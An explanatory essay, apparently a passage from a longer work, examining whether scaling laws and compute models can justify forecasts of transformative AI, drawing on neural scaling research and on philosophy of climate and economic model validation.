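# Can scaling trends and compute models justify extrapolation to transformative AI?

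## What is being extrapolated, and how far

Transformative AI is AI that changes society or the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody has yet observed such a change, so anyone who forecasts its date must extrapolate from patterns in existing AI systems to conditions those systems have not encountered. Some forecasters extend a fitted trend, while others build a compute model, a simulation that turns assumptions about computing power, algorithms and feedback into a distribution of arrival dates. Both methods extrapolate well beyond the data, and whether this is justified depends on what the forecaster extrapolates and how far.

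The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers a small example. It forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version of the forecast uses three numbers from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters: AI now makes programmers at AI companies 2 times as fast, the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

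The data behind those numbers are thin. The growth rate relies on two surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic, seven months apart, which gave speed-ups of 1.25 and 4. Taken at face value, they imply a doubling time of about two months, but Kokotajlo used a longer one, partly in deference to colleagues. The starting level is also disputed. A study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks its figures are too low. If the same curve starts at 1.04, it takes 44 months instead of 21. And even if an Automated Coder arrived on time, it would be an event inside an AI company, which is a smaller change than the industrial revolution.

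### Transformative AI and its stand-ins

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The rough version is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

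- it can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition;
- it can perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016;
- it drives the transition directly, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

Neither definition strictly implies the other, because the test about jobs and wages concerns what AI could do, while the rough definition concerns what happens to the world afterwards. Open Philanthropy later found that most people who encountered the rough definition misunderstood it, perhaps because of loose talk about a "4th industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raises the harder objection that, even given a list of impressive AI advances, it is far from obvious what would make the resulting change "comparable"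 to the industrial revolution.

Forecasters therefore usually predict something narrower. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, forecasts when AI R&D will be 99% automated. Surveys of researchers often ask about high-level machine intelligence, and the AI Futures Project also forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

| Milestone | What it requires | Where one would look for it |
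|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would sooner lose its programmers than its coding AI | One occupation, in one company |
| 99% automation of AI R&D | AI can do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development | AI companies |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human | Tests of ability across professions |
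| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Tests of ability against experts |
| Transformative AI | AI brings about a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution | The economy and society at large |

The choice of target can matter more than the choice of method. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions, but the targets also differ in kind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when organisations deploy it, and when society measurably changes.

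### The quantities on the axes

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train an AI system. For a language model, a common approximation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text. By this approximation, Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

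Algorithms also improve, so forecasters often use effective compute instead of raw compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it in the usual way, as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run with that method counts as 3 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP.

That multiplier cannot be defined without first choosing a measure of "the same capability", as the AI Futures Project points out. It may also vary with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm worth a factor of 2 in small runs and 1,000 in very large ones. For the multiplier's growth, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts the standard estimate of about 3× a year for 2012 to 2023 with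 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025. The higher range includes improvements made after the main training run, so the two estimates do not measure quite the same thing. A forecaster still has to choose a growth rate, and over five years 3× a year compounds to about 240, while 16× compounds to about a million.

The remaining quantities describe results. Loss measures how badly a language model predicts held-out text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each actual next token, so lower is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Researchers estimate it by comparing AI success rates on tasks with the time people need for them.

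A time horizon means little without a specified kind of task and success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon would be years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the predicted horizon was more like hours or days.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to compute, model size and data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the version that has become standard:

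L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, and N and D are parameters and training tokens as before. The other five symbols are constants fitted to the data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and got noticeably different values for the constants, because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early.

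| Constant | Meaning | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Loss that even an ideal model would have, since text is partly unpredictable | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | Size of the penalty for having a finite model | 406 | 482 |
| α | How fast that penalty shrinks as parameters increase | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | Size of the penalty for finite training data | 411 | 2,085 |
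| β | How fast that penalty shrinks as data increase | 0.285 | 0.366 |

With the refitted values, the formula gives Chinchilla a predicted loss of 1.97 (1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, with each part rounded). Increasing both parameters and data tenfold, which takes a hundred times the compute, lowers the predicted loss to 1.89, a drop of less than 5%. The formula doesn't show whether that drop is the difference between a chatbot and a working scientist or makes hardly any practical difference.

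The formula predicts loss on a given kind of text, for a given model design and training method, and shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the existing model Gopher was far too large for its compute. To check, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute, and it outperformed Gopher on almost every test. But the formula doesn't include calendar dates, prices, improvements in algorithms or tasks, so a forecaster has to get these from elsewhere.

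### From spending to transformation

Forecasting a new industrial revolution from AI spending requires at least five inferences: from spending and chips to compute, from compute to loss, from loss to test scores, from test scores to real work, and from real work to transformation. Each inference has its own evidence, and any of them can fail even if the earlier ones hold.

Epoch AI attributes the fivefold annual growth in training compute to more chips per run, better chips and longer runs. Run length has grown about 1.4× a year, but this will probably end soon. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that developers will reach that length around 2027. Without longer runs, growth has been nearer 3.6× a year. Meanwhile, the computing power of all AI chips sold has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Leading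 companies can grow faster than the world's supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects them to exhaust this option within a few years. Continued scaling would then require the whole build-out to accelerate, with capital spending already approaching $1 trillion a year. Even if the scaling law is correct, progress could therefore come later than forecast if companies don't buy enough chips.

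Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would leave its test scores uncertain. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every part of The Pile, a large text collection, and scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. Yet it did worse in four of those subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe more generally how average loss falls smoothly while individual tasks may improve, level off or get worse. When they used a standard curve to predict future test scores from the true future loss, the error was around four times as large for unfamiliar families of models as for new runs of familiar ones.

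Extrapolating from test scores to real work is difficult partly because we don't know which score to look for. The AI Futures Project used to anchor its forecast for the Automated Coder milestone to time horizons. It now gives that method less weight than the coding speed-up, because it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to the milestone, or whether any finite one would.

The last step depends on adoption. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first use of electricity, but also that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A forecaster could correctly predict the month the Automated Coder arrives and still be wrong by decades about when the economy is transformed.

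Many forecasts skip some of these links. The METR note goes directly from effective compute to the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties the growth of time horizons to the growth of compute, so halving compute growth also halves time horizon growth. Skipping links makes the models simpler and leaves fewer parameters to guess, but a single fitted or assumed constant then has to account for all the skipped inferences.

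### How far past the data

Interpolation is prediction inside the calibration range, the range of conditions that the data cover, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. In *Escape from Model Land*, Thompson argues that confidence in an interpolation comes from data, while confidence in an extrapolation comes from expert judgement about whether the model's assumptions will continue to hold.

A scaling formula's close fit to the data within the observed range is weak evidence that it will predict well outside that range. In *Skaling* (2026), the standard formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in one large set of training runs, yet its error is about three times as large in far extrapolation as in interpolation. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that the formula described the full dataset from Hoffmann and colleagues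 well, but when fitted only to the lower-compute runs, it did worse on the higher-compute ones, across a gap in compute of up to 50×.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tested how tightly the data constrain the extrapolation. For four published sets of runs, they searched for every version of the formula that fitted at least as well as the one the usual procedure returns, and extended them all to 300 times the largest run. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is a difference of 1.6 to 3.1 years, in what is probably the best-understood step of the extrapolation. A more thorough search usually narrows the spread but may not remove it. On synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold.

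Forecasts of transformative AI extrapolate much further than 300×. In their fixed-compute experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues used budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a range of 2.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They tested the result by training Chinchilla with about 190 times the compute at the top of that range. Their projections extend to 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over four million times the top of the range, and they acknowledge significant uncertainty at such distances. Grok 4's training compute is already five orders of magnitude above the top of the range.

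The METR forecast extrapolates further still, from less data. Kwa assumes that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026, and that the share then rises along an S-shaped curve. Across the note's range of slopes, going from 50% to 99% takes between a thousand and 240 million times more effective compute. Kwa calls both the starting share and the slope "basically educated guesses". Testing the forecast against earlier years is probably not feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

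Those who forecast from trends reply that a trend, though imperfect, is the best guide available, and that the alternative is usually a guess with no data behind it. Others hold that only a model of the mechanism can justify the extrapolation. They can cite Li and Maddison, whose model of the training process predicted losses better than the standard formula did at up to 1,000 times the compute of its data. Sceptics of both accept that trends and mechanisms are informative but deny that either supports a dated forecast. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, want planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as dates to plan around.

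## When a model can be trusted beyond the data it was fitted to

Earth scientists debated this question long before AI forecasters did. They build computer models of groundwater, ice and climate, and often have to use the results decades before anyone can check them. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify or validate such a model, if that means showing that it is true. Natural systems are never closed, so something outside the model can always interfere. Different models can also give the same output, so a match with observations doesn't show which one is right. Inferring from the match that a model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it rained because the street is wet, when a burst pipe could also explain the water.

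A groundwater model can reproduce twenty years of well levels because its rainfall and rock properties are correct, or because it assumes too much rain and rock that drains too fast, and the two errors cancel. We can't tell which from the well record alone, but the two versions will predict different levels once the rainfall changes. Past fit is therefore at best partial support for a model's future predictions.

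Oreskes and colleagues concluded that models are valuable mainly as heuristics, or aids to thinking. Their argument is sound, but it applies equally to tomorrow's weather forecast and a forecast for 2100. People have good reason to trust tomorrow's forecast more, so a usable criterion for trusting models has to distinguish between the two.

### Adequacy for purpose

Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2020) raises a further objection to the idea of confirming a model. Modellers usually know from the outset that their model is false, because they simplified it on purpose. For example, the land in one climate model is only 3.5 metres deep (Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton, *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, 2010). Testing whether such a model is true is therefore pointless. It can also mislead, because someone who takes a good fit as confirming the whole model may then trust other results that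 the simplifications have distorted. Parker would test the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a stated purpose.

Adequacy can mean two things. A model is adequate in one instance if using it on that occasion achieves the user's purpose. Parker imagines a climate scientist who uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950 and gets the right answer. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often give wrong answers about other changes in the climate.

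A model is adequate for a type of use if people who use it that way, in those circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose. Parker's example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near. Its developers want forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center to predict, almost always correctly, whether the surge will pass a hazardous level at particular places within 48 hours. A lucky guess can succeed on one occasion but can hardly meet that standard. If someone names the right year for an AI milestone, their method has worked once, and it would take a run of similar successes to show that it is reliable.

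The second standard applies only under particular conditions. Parker defines a type of use in terms of the user, the method and the background circumstances, and for the storm-surge model the circumstances include a climate like today's. The same model might fail in a warmer world with different storms, and that failure would be consistent with its record. Extrapolation changes the circumstances, so a good record doesn't automatically show that the model will work in the new ones.

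Evidence that a model is adequate can come from how modellers built it. If a climate model treats the ocean as a slab with no internal motion, it can't show how ocean currents will change, however well it fits past temperatures. Evidence can also come from comparing forecasts with outcomes in a sample of the intended uses. Sometimes nobody wants to wait for the outcome, as with a model of how radioactive material would spread after a breach at a local reactor. Testers can then try the model on other materials in other places, but success in places with simple terrain is only weak support if the reactor stands among hills. Parker accepts that it is often hard to judge how much a success in one setting counts in another.

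The philosopher Joel Katzav argued that if we can hardly ever tell whether a climate model is adequate for long-range prediction, we should ask only whether its results are real possibilities, roughly outcomes that we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve. Similarly, a compute model might be adequate for showing that transformative AI could arrive within ten years but inadequate for estimating how likely that is. Knowing that it could happen may be enough for a government to make a plan.

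### Weather-like and climate-like tasks

Thompson and Leonard Smith sort forecasting tasks by whether direct tests are possible. In a weather-like task, forecasters can compare the same model with outcomes many times. A weather model that produces a forecast every six hours for five years gives them about 7,300 comparisons. Forecasting exchange rates and oil prices is also weather-like. In a climate-like task, the outcome comes too late to test the model, or there is only one outcome. Examples include predicting what would happen to the euro if Greece left it and whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which scientists did try to calculate. A task is also climate-like if the system changes so much between forecasts that each one needs a substantially different model.

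Model-land is Thompson and Smith's name for the imaginary world in which the model is perfect and the share of simulations with a given result equals that result's real probability. One of the two ways out they describe applies to tasks like weather forecasting, where forecasters can repeatedly test the model out of sample, on data that played no part in building it. Such tests also show how far ahead the model is useful. Meteorologists could run today's weather models a year forward, but the result would contain less information than a table of past temperatures for that date.

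For climate-like tasks, experts can judge how far to trust the model. They look at how well it reproduces the past, list its known defects, and say how far they expect reality to depart from it, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) did for its temperature ranges. This is a weaker check, since the experts can be wrong too. But presenting the raw output also involves a judgement, because it implausibly assumes that the model's structure is perfect.

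Forecasting the arrival of transformative AI is like forecasting the climate. The arrival happens at most once, and companies and governments have to make their decisions beforehand. Many related forecasts are more like weather forecasts, because researchers can predict the next model's loss or benchmark score and check the result within months. Success at these forecasts is evidence that similar ones can be trusted. Whether it also supports a forecast of the arrival date depends on the inferences needed to get from a test score to a changed economy.

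Thompson and Smith call an event a Big Surprise if it lies outside a model and turns out to matter. A model's probabilities are conditional on its assumptions. When a Big Surprise occurs, those assumptions no longer hold, and the forecaster has to discard the probabilities instead of updating them. Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, many central banks used models of the economy that had no financial sector. A banking collapse could not happen in those models, so no number of simulations would have produced one.

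Modellers can add a missing process once they notice it, but the model may still leave out others. The addition can even make things worse, because each added process brings uncertain parameters and new interactions, as MetLink (2020) explains for climate models. Similarly, if a compute model leaves out wars, none of its runs will show a war delaying transformative AI.

### Three reasons to trust a long-range projection

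*Building Confidence in Climate Model Projections* (Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn, 2017) discusses three reasons for thinking a model adequate when direct tests are out of reach: empirical accuracy, robustness (agreement with other models) and support from background knowledge. According to the paper, even all three together are not sufficient. Each gives some support, which further information can strengthen.

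A model's empirical accuracy, or how well its results match observations, is weaker evidence than it looks because modellers can often adjust a model until it fits. Elisabeth Lloyd, in the first half of Lloyd and Parker's *Confirmation and Climate Models* (2009), describes Jeffrey Kiehl's comparison of 11 climate models. The models differed by a factor of two in how strongly the climate responds to a given push towards warming or cooling, and by a factor of three in the push from aerosols, fine particles that on balance cool the planet. All of them still simulated the twentieth-century climate well, because stronger aerosol cooling can offset higher sensitivity. Kiehl thought the differences would matter less in future, as greenhouse gases come to dominate. That may be true of the aerosol differences, but the models would still differ twofold in sensitivity.

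Lloyd argues that a model's fit is more convincing when it covers several kinds of data. Two pieces of evidence that independently support a hypothesis support it more strongly together than either does alone. A climate model that gets temperature right doesn't automatically get rainfall or wind right, so each further success adds evidence. The most telling successes are those that modellers could not have built in. Climate models reproduced the observed change in the height of the tropopause, the boundary between the lower and upper atmosphere, although modellers had not used that information in developing them. The models also simulate the main features of the last ice age, 21,000 years ago, when ice sheets were large and greenhouse gases low, which tests them outside the range of recent conditions.

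By this standard, a scaling law's fit to 400 training runs is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all the runs show the same kind of success with the same variable. Correct predictions about a different variable would add more support than another hundred similar runs.

Background knowledge is whatever scientists have reason to believe apart from the model's fit to the data. Climate models incorporate the conservation of energy and mass, which everyone expects to hold through 2100. Separate evidence can also support individual parts of a model. Laboratories have measured how air and water absorb light, and the formulas for clouds are based on field observations. Some philosophers would prefer modellers to derive such formulas from theory. Lloyd replies that the models aren't meant to test the theory, and that good measurements are enough to support a formula.

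This third reason is the most directly relevant to extrapolation, because it can explain why a relation should hold beyond the data collected so far. A trend line alone is weakest here, because almost any cause could have produced the same past values, and those causes could lead to almost any future.

### When agreement among models counts

Robustness needs more care than the other two, because forecasters appeal to it readily. If several models with different simplifications all give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. The biologist Richard Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," and the argument depends on the models being independent.

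Pirtle and colleagues searched six leading climate journals from 1990 onwards and found 118 articles that treated agreement among models as a reason for confidence. They found only one limited attempt to measure how independent the models were. Of the 23 models behind the IPCC's fourth assessment, some were successive versions of the same model, and others differed mainly in resolution. Research groups had exchanged staff, ideas and computer code since the 1960s, and hardly anyone wrote a new model from scratch. Agreement adds little confidence when the models are nearly identical, just as a second microscope adds little if it is almost the same as the first and is used on the same slide.

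Parker (2011) concludes in *When Climate Models Agree* that when present climate models agree on an interesting hypothesis about the future, their agreement doesn't by itself justify calling the hypothesis likely or becoming significantly more confident in it.

Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, offers the best reply, which is that agreement can be strong evidence even when the models are far from independent. Let h be a hypothesis, E the results of all the models together, and e the result of any one of them. Then

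P(E|h) / P(E|not h) = S × the product of P(e|h) / P(e|not h) over all the models

The left side is the factor by which the results should multiply the odds on h. S corrects for dependence between the models: it equals 1 if they are independent and falls below 1 if they would tend to agree even when h is false. Dethier takes ten poor models, each only 1.5 times as likely to indicate h when h is true as when it is false, and sets S at a pessimistic 0.2. The factor is then 0.2 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 12, so someone who began at even odds should end up more than 90% confident in h.

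The conclusion depends heavily on S. If the ten models are exact copies of one another, nine of their results add nothing. S is then 1 / 1.5⁹, or about 1/38, so the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5 and confidence goes from 50% to 60%. The reply therefore refutes the view that partial dependence makes agreement worthless, but someone still has to find out how dependent the models are, which is the task Pirtle and colleagues set.

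Dethier also points out that, even when models are independent, their agreement can help to decide between a hypothesis and its denial but not between overlapping ranges. If every model puts the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide between 1.5 and 4.5°C, every model also puts it between 1 and 5°C, so agreement gives no reason to prefer the narrower range. Similarly, if five compute models all predict transformative AI before 2045, they also all predict it before 2060. Their agreement might favour "before 2045" over "later", provided they don't all take their growth rates from the same source, but it can't show how precise the forecast should be.

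### Carrying a regularity into a new setting

Extrapolating from one population to another raises a more basic problem than modeling a system scientists can observe. The philosopher Daniel Steel called it the extrapolator's circle. To apply a result from mice to people, a researcher has to know that mice and people are alike in the relevant respects. Learning this seems to require knowing how the process works in people, and a researcher who already knew that wouldn't need the mice. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott treats many of the difficulties in studying language models as questions about the limits of extrapolation.

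Steel's solution is comparative process tracing, which *Models and mechanisms* also defends for animal research. The researcher works out the steps of the mechanism in the animal, then compares the animal with humans only at the steps where the two are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould, causes liver cancer in rats but has little such effect in mice. The difference lies mainly in how well the liver neutralises the poison, and at that step humans are closer to rats. Researchers could therefore learn that rats were the better guide without running the whole experiment on humans.

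The method works because human livers already exist and can be sampled, whereas a forecaster can't sample an AI system from 2035. The nearest equivalent is to compare today's small and large systems step by step and look for places where the mechanism changes with size. This can remove part of the circularity, but it can't detect a step that appears only beyond the largest existing system.

John Norton's material theory of induction, which he set out in 2003, holds that inductive inferences are justified by facts about their subject rather than by a general rule such as "it has always been so, therefore it will be so". We can infer from a few samples of bismuth that melt at 271°C that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element generally share a melting point. The same inference from a few samples of wax that melt at 91°C is weak, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.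 On this view, ten years of steady growth support predicting an eleventh only so far as some fact about the growth makes it likely to last.

Critics object that we know those facts only by earlier inductions, which need further facts, and so on without end. Norton answers that scientific inferences support one another in a network and don't need a single universal rule as a foundation. Forecasters object, more practically, that the relevant facts may be unknown in a young field, and that a long steady trend is some evidence of a stable cause even if nobody has identified it. That seems right, so an unexplained trend deserves some weight. But a long extrapolation also depends on where the cause will stop operating, and the trend doesn't show that.

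In economics, the patterns that models are fitted to often depend on human behaviour, which responds to policy. Robert Lucas built his 1976 critique on this point. Economists had observed that inflation tended to be higher when unemployment was lower. This pattern was real, but it depended on how much inflation people expected. If a government tries to exploit it by accepting more inflation in exchange for more jobs, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the pattern shifts.

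The critique applies to some parts of an AI forecast more than others. Training compute has grown because companies chose to pay for it, and disappointing profits, new laws or an alarming forecast could change that choice. The relation between compute and loss depends on the text and the training method, not directly on investors' expectations.

Christopher Sims, another economist, replied to Lucas that real changes of regime are rare. Most policy changes are of a kind people have seen before, so relations estimated from past data often continue to hold. Lucas showed that a regularity may fail, but concluding that a particular one will fail requires evidence. His preferred remedy, modelling the preferences and technology that underlie behaviour, has also had problems. Economists who accepted his critique and tried this produced the central-bank models that lacked a financial sector.

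### Small errors of structure

According to the hawkmoth argument, a slightly wrong model can give very wrong answers. The name alludes to the butterfly effect, in which a tiny change in the starting state of a chaotic system leads to a very different outcome. Forecasters can handle the butterfly effect by running the model from many slightly different starting states and treating the results as a distribution. Thompson and Smith argue that a tiny error in the equations is just as damaging and has no such remedy, because the distribution becomes more misleading over time even when the starting information is perfect. Running many different models doesn't solve this, because there are infinitely many possible model structures and Thompson and Smith see no clear way to assign probabilities to them.

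Stephen Smale proved a theorem in the 1960s that provides the mathematical support. Two systems are topologically conjugate if continuous stretching and bending can turn the paths of the first into those of the second, so both show the same kind of behavior. Smale's result implies that for many systems, an arbitrarily small change in the equations can produce a system that is not topologically conjugate to the original.

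Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin answered in 2016 that the argument relies too much on analogy. Its best-known illustration was a simple equation for the number of fish in a pond, where a slight alteration ruined the probability forecasts within a few steps. The example shows that such failures are possible, but climate scientists mostly ask about averages over decades under a strong and growing influence from greenhouse gases. A system that is unpredictable from moment to moment can still have very predictable statistics, as the blog Science of Doom (2011) also points out.

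Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Winsberg argued on mathematical grounds in 2019 that topological conjugacy is a yes-or-no property, and that losing it implies nothing about how far apart two forecasts will be, or how soon. Smale's theorem gives no growth rate for structural errors, whereas the butterfly effect has one for errors in initial conditions. These replies seem to refute the claim that small structural errors generally ruin a forecast, but they don't show that any particular model is safe from them.

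The argument doesn't apply directly to trend lines in any case, because it concerns systems whose state at each moment determines the next, so that errors compound. Errors in the slope of a straight trend line don't compound. If the slope is 5% too steep, the predicted rise is 5% too large, whether after one year or twenty. The risk is that the true curve has a different shape. The table shows four quantities that all start at 1 and grow under simple, non-chaotic rules.

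| Growth rule | Value at time 1 | Value at time 5 | Value at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: growth rate = x | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| S-curve with a ceiling: growth rate = x(1 − x/1,000) | 2.7 | 129 | 957 |
| Slightly weaker feedback: growth rate = x^0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| Slightly stronger feedback: growth rate = x^1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | Infinite |

With noisy data up to time 1, nobody could tell these rules apart. By time 10 they differ by more than a factor of twenty, and one has no finite value. The last two rows matter most for compute models in which AI speeds up AI research, because the strength of the feedback is a structural assumption in those models. So a forecaster who rejects the hawkmoth argument may still have to worry about small structural errors.

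### Four questions for any extrapolation

These arguments can be summarized as four questions. One bad answer can outweigh several good ones, so the answers don't add up to a score. For example, a model that treats the ocean as motionless can't be trusted to predict currents, even if its other answers are good.

1. Was it tested out of sample? The test should use data that played no part in building the model, and it should resemble the intended use. A test one year ahead counts for less when the forecast runs to twenty.
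2. Is the mechanism understood? Someone who knows why a relation holds can say where it should stop. Independent evidence for the parts of a mechanism helps even when nobody can test the whole.
3. Do independent methods agree? Forecasts that share data, growth rates or authors may agree for that reason alone. It also matters whether they agree on a yes-or-no answer or only on a range wide enough to hold them all.
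4. Will the conditions persist? A relation that depends on people's choices can fail when their incentives change, even if it has passed every test so far and its mechanism is clear. Past data can show which conditions the relation needed, but whether those conditions will last is a separate forecast.

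## Theory: why loss falls as a power law, and where it should stop

The inference from compute to loss has more data behind it than any other step between AI spending and transformation, so it is the most likely place to find a mechanism that a forecaster could rely on. In a power law, every tenfold increase in scale multiplies the removable part of the loss by the same factor, which depends on the exponent. Ten times as many parameters leave 45% of the removable loss if the exponent is 0.35, and 84% if it is 0.076. A theory that explained the exponent might also show at what scale the pattern should end.

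### Dividing up the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the idea that a network simplifies its data. A page of text or an image is a huge array of numbers, but the features that matter for prediction may vary in far fewer independent directions. The data manifold is the space of those features, and d is its number of directions. The power law then follows in three steps:

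1. Cut the manifold into small cubes of side s. Covering it takes about s^−d cubes. If the network spends a fixed number of parameters on each cube, N is proportional to s^−d.
2. Inside each cube, the network approximates the true function with a straight-line (linear) piece. The true function curves away from that piece by an amount proportional to s².
3. The removable loss grows with the square of the error, so it is proportional to s⁴, which equals N^(−4/d).

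The predicted exponent is 4/d. Halving the side of the cubes takes 2^d times as many parameters, so when d is large, loss falls slowly and the power law can last for many orders of magnitude.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks, which let them choose d, and the exponents matched the predicted 4/d. Language models fit the prediction less well. Their exponent of about 0.076 implies a d of 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a d of at least 90 inside the models, which would give an exponent of 0.044 or less. They treat 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, because a function with simple structure is easier to approximate than a typical one. The language result is consistent with that limit, but the theory leaves the exponent's actual value largely unexplained.

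The account suggests ways the power law could end. The network may run out of data, or its loss may reach the floor set by noise in the data. The manifold might also be shaped like a pancake, wide in some directions and very thin in others. Small networks would learn only the wide directions. Once larger networks had learned those, further progress would depend on the thin directions too, so d would rise and the exponent would presumably fall. Researchers could not predict this change from the small networks' results.

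### Four scaling regimes

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to cases where data are limited too. There are four regimes, depending on whether parameters or data are scarce and which of the two a developer increases.

| Scarce resource | Resource the developer adds | What happens to the loss | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Parameters | Falls as the network divides the manifold more finely | Depends on d, usually below 1 |
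| Data | Data | Falls as training examples lie closer together | Depends on d, usually below 1 |
| Parameters | Data | Approaches a plateau set by the parameters | 1 |
| Data | Parameters | Approaches a plateau set by the data | 1, measured in network width |

Bahri and colleagues call the first two regimes resolution-limited and the last two variance-limited. The exponent of 1 comes from ordinary statistics. A network trained on D random examples differs from the one that unlimited data would produce, and the variance of an average over D examples shrinks as 1/D, whatever the data are about.

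The regime changes when the scarce resource becomes plentiful and another becomes the limit. Suppose a developer trains larger and larger networks on the same text. At first parameters are scarce, and the loss follows a long, slow power law. Eventually the text becomes the limit, and the curve bends towards a plateau that only more text can lower. A line fitted to the early results would continue below that plateau. Developers avoid the bend by increasing parameters and data together, so the fitted law depends on their continuing to find enough similar data.

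In experiments, the variance-limited exponents were close to 1 across many architectures and datasets. The resolution-limited exponents matched 4/d in teacher-student tests, but the relation was less clear for standard image datasets. Bahri and colleagues consider the resolution-limited regimes closer to real training, so the theory is less accurate in the regimes that matter most to forecasters.

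### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the power law by supposing that prediction depends on many separate skills or facts, which a network either has or lacks, and that the network learns the most useful ones first. If the k-th skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), then after n skills the removable loss is the sum of the remaining shares, which is proportional to n^−α. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and this loss falls as N^−α.

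To test this on language models, Michaud and colleagues measured how loss falls with size in the Pythia family and found an exponent of 0.083 for the six smallest models. They left out the seventh and largest because it didn't fit the trend. They then grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions by the internal parts each seemed to rely on, and used these groups as a rough stand-in for skills. The theory implies that group sizes fall with a slope of −1.083, and they found about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

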